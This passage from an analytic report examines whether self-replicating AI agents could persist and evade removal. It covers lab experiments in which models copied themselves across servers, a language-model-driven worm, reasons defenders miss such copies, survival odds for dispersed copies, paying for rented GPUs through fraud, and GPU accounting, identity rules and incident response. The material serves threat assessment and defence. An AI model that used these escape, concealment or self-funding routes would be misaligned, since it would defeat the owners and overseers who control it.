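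Air and colleagues report this chain as a single demonstration and give no failure rate. Their setup also made the task much easier, because every machine in the chain had a suitable GPU, an easily exploited weakness and the address of the next target. They think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

### What a defender could have noticed

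Air and colleagues list four signs of this kind of copying: large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new inference processes and network scanning. They also give four reasons why a defender might miss them:

- The agents did not always move the files in the same way.
- They set up each copy differently.
- Large model transfers and inference servers are normal at organisations that work with AI.
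- Each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, which is faster than people usually investigate an incident.

The first two are problems mainly for security tools that look for a particular program, file or setting. A copy made with a different transfer method or configuration would still be 119 gigabytes and still take up GPU memory.

The argument from speed depends on how many suitable targets there are. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes with a median detection time of 10 days, from an older Mandiant report. Owners might notice a language model sooner, but if the agent had a ready supply of vulnerable GPU servers, it would have time to make many more copies even if owners detected it within a day.

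### A worm with a few shared models

Guan and colleagues studied a larger network in June 2026. They built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, and used a language model to choose its actions. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so they stop spreading when owners fix the flaws those attacks exploit. This one could work out a different approach for each machine.

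The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices such as cameras. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines on average and installed itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. It sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers checked the machines directly instead of relying only on its logs.

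Most machines the worm reached did not run a language model. Only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs. The other 28 could run the agent program, which sent its requests to a model elsewhere, so most copies of the worm depended on a few copies of the model.

The five GPU machines had no real GPUs in the main runs. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs for 15 networks running at the same time, so they put the models in a shared pool outside the networks. Each request passed back along the chain of copies to the first machine, which forwarded it to the pool. Removing the first machine would presumably have cut off all the others from the pool, although they designed the worm to have no single point of failure.

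Guan and colleagues tested installation on real GPUs separately. In 32 attempts, they gave the agent full control of a GPU machine and left it to install the model, start it and launch a new copy of the worm that used it. This worked 22 times (68.8%). On the same machines, launching a copy that could use a model running elsewhere worked 30 times (93.8%). Installing the model required more supporting software and configuration, and the researchers expect that better preparation would close much of the gap.

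At that rate, a worm that gained control of all five GPU machines and tried once on each would end up with three or four working models. That would be enough to serve many footholds, but far fewer than 20.4.

### Five days for half a network

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, while the chain across four countries needed less than an hour per machine. Air and colleagues told their agent which machine to attack, whereas the worm had to explore an unfamiliar network, choose among different kinds of machines and recover from failures. Each target took hundreds of requests to the model, and only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded.

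The five-day figure may also be optimistic for the attacker, because the shared pool gave the worm the computing power of several GPU machines from the start. A worm that began with one GPU might wait longer for answers. Guan and colleagues note that defenders have more time to respond to such a worm than to one that repeats a fixed attack at network speed, though they expect faster hardware and better models to shorten that time.

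### How small the visible part can be

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent program that used 35 to 47 megabytes of memory and at most 0.31% of the processor. The 8-billion-parameter model directing the program ran outside the container that the researchers measured, so those figures don't show that a complete AI attacker would be hard to notice. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights alone would take up 4 gigabytes, roughly a hundred times as much memory as the program.

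You et al. warn against treating their measurement as evidence of stealth, and say that running the model on a victim's machine would be far more conspicuous. They did not build anything that could persist there.

The small model used less memory but was also much less capable. It completed 6 of 55 tasks (10.9%) across three runs against a practice machine full of known weaknesses. It succeeded on the same two services each time, where the scan results pointed directly to the right action. The researchers did not test whether simple rules could have done as well without a model, so the model may have contributed little even to those six successes. Other models of that size might do better.

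### Arriving is not the same as staying

These experiments measured whether a model could copy itself to a machine and start running, but not whether it could keep running there for weeks while an owner used the machine and a security team looked for intruders. The table compares the two main studies against the four conditions for staying on a machine.

| Condition | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
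|---|---|---|
| Restart | Success did not require surviving a reboot | The researchers left out persistence features |
| Files | The agent had to put the weights on the target, but nobody tried to delete them | The separate GPU test required a working installation, but nobody tried to delete it |
| Hardware | The researchers supplied suitable GPUs | The main runs used a shared pool; the separate test used real GPUs |
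| Notice | The targets had no defensive layers | The network had no active defences, and the researchers left out concealment |

Air and colleagues counted a run as successful as soon as the copy answered. In the Toronto experiment, no copy could run for more than seven days, half the median dwell time in Mandiant's latest figures. A fairer test of persistence would last several weeks and use machines whose owners restart them, run their own GPU jobs and respond to alerts.

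Guan and colleagues deliberately left out concealment because it would have made the worm more useful to criminals without helping to show that the threat was real. As a result, the worm left consistent traces, such as unusual network connections, newly added access keys and repeated use of the same stolen passwords. The researchers point out that a real attacker could try to avoid leaving these traces.

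That warning is reasonable for logs and connections, but it applies less to a running model's memory and power use, for the same reasons that limit a rootkit.

The experiments may also understate what attackers could do, because neither study trained its models further for the task, and Air and colleagues used general-purpose agent software without adapting it. Stronger models and better software would probably raise the rate at which models succeed in copying themselves to other machines. A higher success rate alone would not show how long a copy lasts once someone starts looking for it.

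### Replacing lost copies

A model might not need to stay hidden if it can replace the copies that defenders remove. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to work this way. If defenders clean one machine, copies elsewhere keep running, send their requests to another GPU and can attack the cleaned machine again. Nobody removed machines during the experiment, so how well this works is untested.

Whether a group of copies grows or shrinks depends on how many new ones each copy makes before its owner removes it:

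new copies per copy = attempts before removal × chance that an attempt succeeds

The group of copies tends to shrink if each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average. The one-GPU model succeeded in 33% of its attempts, so each copy would need about three attempts to replace itself. That might take an afternoon in the laboratory, but finding a target could take up most of the time elsewhere.

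The supply of GPUs is hard to judge. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory for the model they used. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. Both can be true, because many of those GPUs are in data centres that can't be reached from the internet.

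The worm can replace its footholds more easily than its models, since nearly any machine can run the agent program. But the program can't plan its next attack without access to a model. Defenders who find such a worm could therefore check the GPU machines first and block requests to models outside the network, although they would still have to clean the other machines.

### What more copies do to the odds

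A simple example shows what replacement can achieve. Suppose an operator has *n* copies on machines with different owners, and each owner has an 80% chance of finding and removing their copy within a month. The 80% is an invented figure. If the owners' discoveries are independent and the operator makes no new copies during the month, then:

chance that at least one copy survives = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

chance that nobody finds any copy = 0.2ⁿ

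A single copy has a 20% chance of surviving, and with ten copies the chance that at least one survives is 89%. But the model's existence stays secret only if all ten go unnoticed, and the chance of that is about one in ten million.

Discoveries are rarely independent, though. One owner may find an address that all the copies contact, or a weakness that let the intruder into every machine, and warn the others. Suppose each discovery has a 10% chance of exposing the whole group, and that every owner then removes their copy. The chance that a given copy does not set off this general alarm is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.92. For the operator to keep at least one copy, there must be no alarm, and the owners must not have found every copy separately:

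chance that at least one copy survives = 0.92ⁿ − 0.72ⁿ

| Copies | At least one survives, independent discoveries | Nobody finds any copy | At least one survives, 10% chance of a general alarm per discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | Less than 0.001% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | Less than 0.001% | 19% |

In the last column, extra copies help the operator at first, but adding more eventually hurts because each copy gives somebody another chance to raise the alarm. An operator with 20 copies does slightly worse than an operator with one.

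The assumption that an alarm removes every copy is strict, since some owners would never hear the warning and others would ignore it. Copies that got in through different weaknesses, as the Toronto worm's did, would also be harder to find from a single clue. But the worm's copies shared stolen passwords and information about their targets, so an investigator who captured one might learn about several others. They were also all inside one company's network, where a single security team could search every machine. Copies on machines with different owners in different countries, like those in the Palisade chain, would be less likely to be removed together.

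Defenders can influence how likely the discovery of one copy is to lead to the discovery of others. If warnings between sites, like the one that exposed the ARCHER intrusion, raised the chance of a general alarm after each discovery from 10% to 30%, the chance that at least one of ten copies survived the month would fall from 40% to 6%.

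## Rented machines and data centres, where heavy GPU use is ordinary

The two-GPU model nearly fills the memory of two H100 cards and can draw 1,400 watts. That load could stand out in a small office, but an AI company running thousands of similar jobs might not notice it.

### One model in four places

Suppose first that the model is on a workstation with two H100s that an engineering firm bought for simulations. Few offices own such a machine. At full power, the cards give off about as much heat as a portable room heater and draw nearly all the power that an ordinary American wall circuit can safely supply continuously. Even without checking logs, an employee could notice the heat, the power use, and that simulations fail whenever the model has already taken the memory.

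On a university cluster with 200 GPUs, a model running on two of them adds about 1% to the GPUs' electricity use when they are all busy, and nobody would notice the heat. But researchers on such clusters usually wait in a queue for GPUs, and many universities give each research group a limited number of GPU-hours. Running two GPUs for 30 days uses 1,440 GPU-hours. If a group has 5,000 for the month, the model uses 29% of them, and somebody in the group will probably ask where they went.

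Commercial cloud providers rent out GPUs and expect customers to keep them busy, so a heavy load alone doesn't look suspicious to the provider. The customer, however, sees the cost. At the prices that Air and colleagues give, two H100s add $3,600 to $5,760 to a 30-day bill. That would raise the bill of a start-up that normally spends $10,000 a month by 36% to 58%, but the bill of a company that spends $1 million by only about half a percent.

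In an AI data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the model uses two of them, or 0.002%, which a meter for the whole building could not detect. The company has a financial reason to know what each card is doing, because H100s are too expensive to waste. However, the ShadowRay campaigns showed that some organisations with AI hardware don't check.

The table compares the four settings at the main observation points.

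| Observation point | Office workstation | University cluster | Cloud account | Large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Two full cards are odd when nobody is running a simulation | Normal if a job accounts for it | Normal for a rented GPU machine | Normal if a job accounts for it |
| Other users' jobs | The owner's own work fails | The queue gets longer | Little effect | Little effect |
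| Record of who started it | Often only the machine's own logs | The scheduler names an account | The provider's log names an account | The scheduler names an account or team |
| Arrival of 119 GB of weights | Could fill the connection for hours | Fairly ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Power and heat | Obvious in one room | About 1% of the GPUs' total | The customer can't see them | Lost in the total |
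| Cost | About $5 a day in electricity | GPU-hours from a group's allowance | $120 to $192 a day | A small part of a team's budget |

Offices show the clearest physical signs of a hidden language model but usually keep the worst records, while the reverse is true in the cloud and in AI data centres. Finding a language model on a machine there reveals little, because most of the machines are running one. Defenders can learn more by checking who authorised the load and who paid for it.

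### The records that answer the question

Four kinds of record help trace GPU use to a person or organisation. A quota limits how many GPUs an account may use, and cloud providers often set it very low for new customers. An account that has never used an H100 may therefore have to request a higher limit, which leaves a dated record of which user asked. Job ownership records connect each running job or rented machine to the account that started it. Invoices connect the account to a budget or payment card. Customer identity checks, which the finance industry calls "know your customer", connect the account to a real person or company.

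These records are most useful when a defender compares them. Suppose the monitoring system of a 1,000-GPU cluster shows 962 cards with nearly full memory, but the scheduler has assigned only 960 to jobs. The defender can find the two unexplained cards without knowing anything about language models.

The comparison fails if the intruder has submitted the model as a job through a student's stolen account, because both systems then show 962. The defender has to go one step further and ask the student:

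unexplained GPUs = GPUs in use − GPUs that an account holder confirms

Asking every account holder would be tedious on a large cluster, but the records narrow down whom to ask. It makes more sense to call a physics student whose account starts running inference software during the summer holiday than a machine-learning group that runs it every day. The check also relies on the account holder's honesty, since an employee running a private project on the company's GPUs will confirm the job.

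This kind of accounting also matters inside AI companies, where the unauthorised user might be the company's own AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that agents inside four leading AI companies in February and March could plausibly have started a small deployment without permission, but could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active company investigation.

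### METR's rogue replication argument

An AI outside its developer's control has no employer's cluster to hide in. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) examines whether such an AI could pay for its own machines. The argument assumes a model that can act without human help and has already got out, for example through theft or an open release. It then needs three premises.

METR's first premise is that rogue agents could earn enough money to pay for GPUs. Its main example is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Each $100 million would rent enough H100s to run 1,400 to 2,300 copies of the two-GPU model for a year.

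For a single copy, the condition is easier to state:

a copy can pay for itself if income per hour > rent per hour + other costs per hour

Renting hardware costs $5 to $8 an hour for the two-GPU model and, according to Air and colleagues, $1 to $2 for the one-GPU model. A competent fraudster could earn more than that, so an agent that can commit fraud reliably could plausibly pay its own rent. But the replication experiments provided the hardware for free, so the models did not have to earn rent, and a model that can install itself on a vulnerable server may still be bad at running a fraud for months.

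The second premise concerns hardware. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name. METR thought this might be an obstacle but probably not a decisive one, because basic identity checks would be unlikely to stop a capable buyer. It also noted that ordinary shops sell gaming GPUs, which it estimated make up about 10% of the world's computing power for inference. The one-GPU model might run on one of these cards, but the trillion-parameter model would need many.

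METR's third premise is that the authorities would struggle to shut the agents down. The agents would spread over many small clusters, so that finding one would not expose the others. After speaking to specialists, METR concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of these clusters hidden. This premise bears most directly on persistence, and it depends heavily on the agents being competent. In the earlier example with 20 copies, a 10% chance that each discovery exposes the whole group was enough to make the operator worse off than with one copy. For METR's dispersed clusters, that chance would need to be much lower.

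METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, but its staff disagreed about how large a population of rogue agents would become. Even if all three premises hold, and an agent can earn enough to pay its rent, find sellers and avoid the police, it might run only a few hundred copies because profitable frauds are limited or because each new cluster takes weeks of work.

When a provider shuts down a server that an AI agent is renting, the agent needs money and a new account to replace it. Shutdowns therefore slow the agent's growth, even if they don't end it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably on its own, but this goes too far for agents that rent their machines.

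The same survey estimated that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete software tasks that take a person weeks. In 2025, GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If task length doubles roughly every four months, as METR has estimated, that figure would have reached about 30 hours by November 2026 and would reach weeks in 2027. The ability to finish a long programming task is also only weak evidence that an agent could keep a criminal business going.

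### Replies to the argument

AI safety researchers have debated this scenario since before METR's post. One objection is that even if a rogue agent made plenty of money through crime, which is hard to prevent, stopping it from paying for computing power would be relatively easy. Fraud can succeed against any of millions of victims, most of whom have no security staff. But powerful GPUs come from a few manufacturers, and much of the rental market consists of registered companies that a government can inspect.

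Defenders of the scenario answer that GPUs are already too widespread for this. Many small companies rent them out, private owners have millions of gaming cards, and some countries might keep their rules loose. Defenders generally concede that governments could shut rogue agents out of most of the supply, and that stricter control over new GPUs would make the agents' position worse each year, but they deny that governments could easily remove the last copies.

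So the two sides are partly answering different questions. Denying an agent most of the world's GPUs would greatly limit what it could do, but some copies could still be running. Even 1% of the data-centre GPUs in Guan and colleagues' estimate would be enough for 75,000 to 100,000 copies of the two-GPU model. That is a small share for someone worried about a rogue AI overtaking the leading companies, but it would still matter to a bank that has to deal with the fraud.

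A second objection is that a larger operation is harder to hide. A few copies can go unnoticed, but thousands of copies that earn hundreds of millions of dollars leave victims, payments and rental contracts that investigators can trace. Splitting the copies into groups helps only if the groups also keep their money and suppliers separate, which makes each group less efficient.

Critics also doubt that rogue agents could keep up with AI companies, which would use far more hardware to build better models and fix the weaknesses that the agents exploit, while people constantly tried to shut the agents down. Legitimate businesses running the same models would also push the price of honest online work down towards the cost of computing, leaving little profit for an agent that pays full rent. Fraud escapes that competition to some extent, so the competition would push rogue agents towards crime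 more than it would rule them out. The argument about keeping up has the same gap as the one about supply, because a copy doesn't have to match the best models to stay on a rented machine. It does have to cope with defenders who use them.

A model with ten trillion parameters, for example, takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each, so it needs at least eight servers with eight H100s apiece. At $2.50 to $4 an hour per card, one copy costs $1.4 million to $2.2 million a year. A successful criminal group might be able to pay that, but the payments would be large and regular, and a provider probably knows its customers of that size by name. As with stolen hardware, rogue replication is much more economical for small models.

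### What identity checks cover now

The claim that payment is easy to block depends on sellers knowing who their customers are. Until recently, US export rules required little of companies that rented out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that these rentals fell outside the rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

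In January 2024, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, proposed a rule aimed at foreign hackers who misuse American cloud services. It would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes similar to those in other industries. The proposal covered foreign customers and the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

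The rule BIS did issue, in November 2026, is instead meant to stop companies from China and certain other countries from using restricted chips through data centres abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones, and can cover chips already installed if their use changes.

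The data centre is expected to find out whether any of its customers belong to the restricted group, and the supplier has to ask the data centre about them, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign. National Law Review adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including those on indirect ownership.

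Such records could help an investigator looking for a rogue agent, but the rule is aimed at much larger users. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The two-GPU model would need less than 0.3% of that, and the ten-trillion-parameter example, with 64 cards, less than a tenth. The rule also concerns where a company is based and who owns it, and does not require anyone to establish that a human is behind an account.

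The rule may change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale notes that BIS earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal powers to regulate remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, which may leave the rule open to challenge.

Providers also check customers themselves, mainly to avoid unpaid bills. These checks can stop a customer whose payment fails, but providers have little commercial reason to ask a customer who pays on time for more information. It is therefore reasonable to argue that governments could cut rogue agents off from rented GPUs, but too optimistic to assume that the rules in late 2026 already do so when a customer wants only two cards.

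### If an agent is already running

Researchers have also begun to plan for what happens when prevention fails. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes it. Responders need to remove the AI before they lift the restrictions, because otherwise it can start again. He warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices, much as malware can remain after a partial clean-up of an ordinary intrusion.

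Containment works by taking away what an AI depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Gruetzemacher describes three classes of measure against a hostile AI. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes denying the AI computing infrastructure and shutting down parts of the network, coordinated internationally. The most severe is shutting down critical infrastructure, including power, which would cause catastrophic damage but is meant to prevent something worse.

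One rented copy of the two-GPU model that could be stopped by closing its account would belong in the mildest class of incident, if it counted at all. Gruetzemacher's definition of lost control covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and a provider can switch off a rented machine in seconds. METR's dispersed population of copies is closer to that definition. But he deliberately leaves out how to detect and verify an incident, which is the hardest part when the copies look like ordinary customers.

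*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, used to test how officials might respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They wanted very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone, so finding out quickly who was responsible became a priority. Records of who rented the attacking machines, and how they paid, would be some of the first evidence to collect.

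Many participants thought that current capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That view is weak evidence about real rogue agents, because the scenario began with the agents already spread across many systems. It is better evidence that officials would want a plan in advance, which participants asked for, along with faster technical analysis and more resilient infrastructure. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, proposes a framework for this kind of planning that emphasises readiness and coordination between the organisations involved. It also recommends stronger safety cultures and systems that are secure by design.

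### Persistence, fraud or misuse by an insider

A customer who rents a machine gets most of what persistence techniques are meant to provide. The provider restarts the machine after a fault, stores the weights and guarantees the GPUs, which meets three of the four conditions for staying. The fourth, going unnoticed, depends on whether the account looks legitimate.

Running a language model on a machine rented under a false name is better described as fraud than as malware persistence. The customer has deceived the provider about their identity, but no computer is compromised, and the program is ordinary inference software running a public model. An employee who runs a private model on the company's GPUs is misusing access that the company granted. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its own training, was in a similar position, although whether an AI can misuse anything in the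 legal sense is debatable.

An intruder who steals a cloud account defrauds the victim by running up charges for new GPU machines, and may also add users and access keys in order to return, which MITRE lists as persistence. Shutting down the machines stops the charges but does not remove the added users or keys, so the victim needs security staff to find those as well as finance staff to find the charges.

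For defenders, the classification determines who should look for the model and what they can do about it. A malware scanner is little help against a program that thousands of companies run on purpose. The people who approve quotas, manage clusters and read invoices are best placed to notice, and many of them have never thought of this as security work. A customer who checks spending only when the monthly invoice arrives could pay $5,760 for the two-GPU model before anyone asks about it, while a daily spending alert could prompt someone to ask after less than $200.

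The remedies also differ. After an ordinary intrusion, the owner rebuilds the machine and changes the passwords. An employer can withdraw an employee's access and ask for an explanation. A provider that discovers a false customer can close the account and keep the records for investigators, but it has no infected system to clean. Whoever was behind the account then needs another identity and another way to pay.
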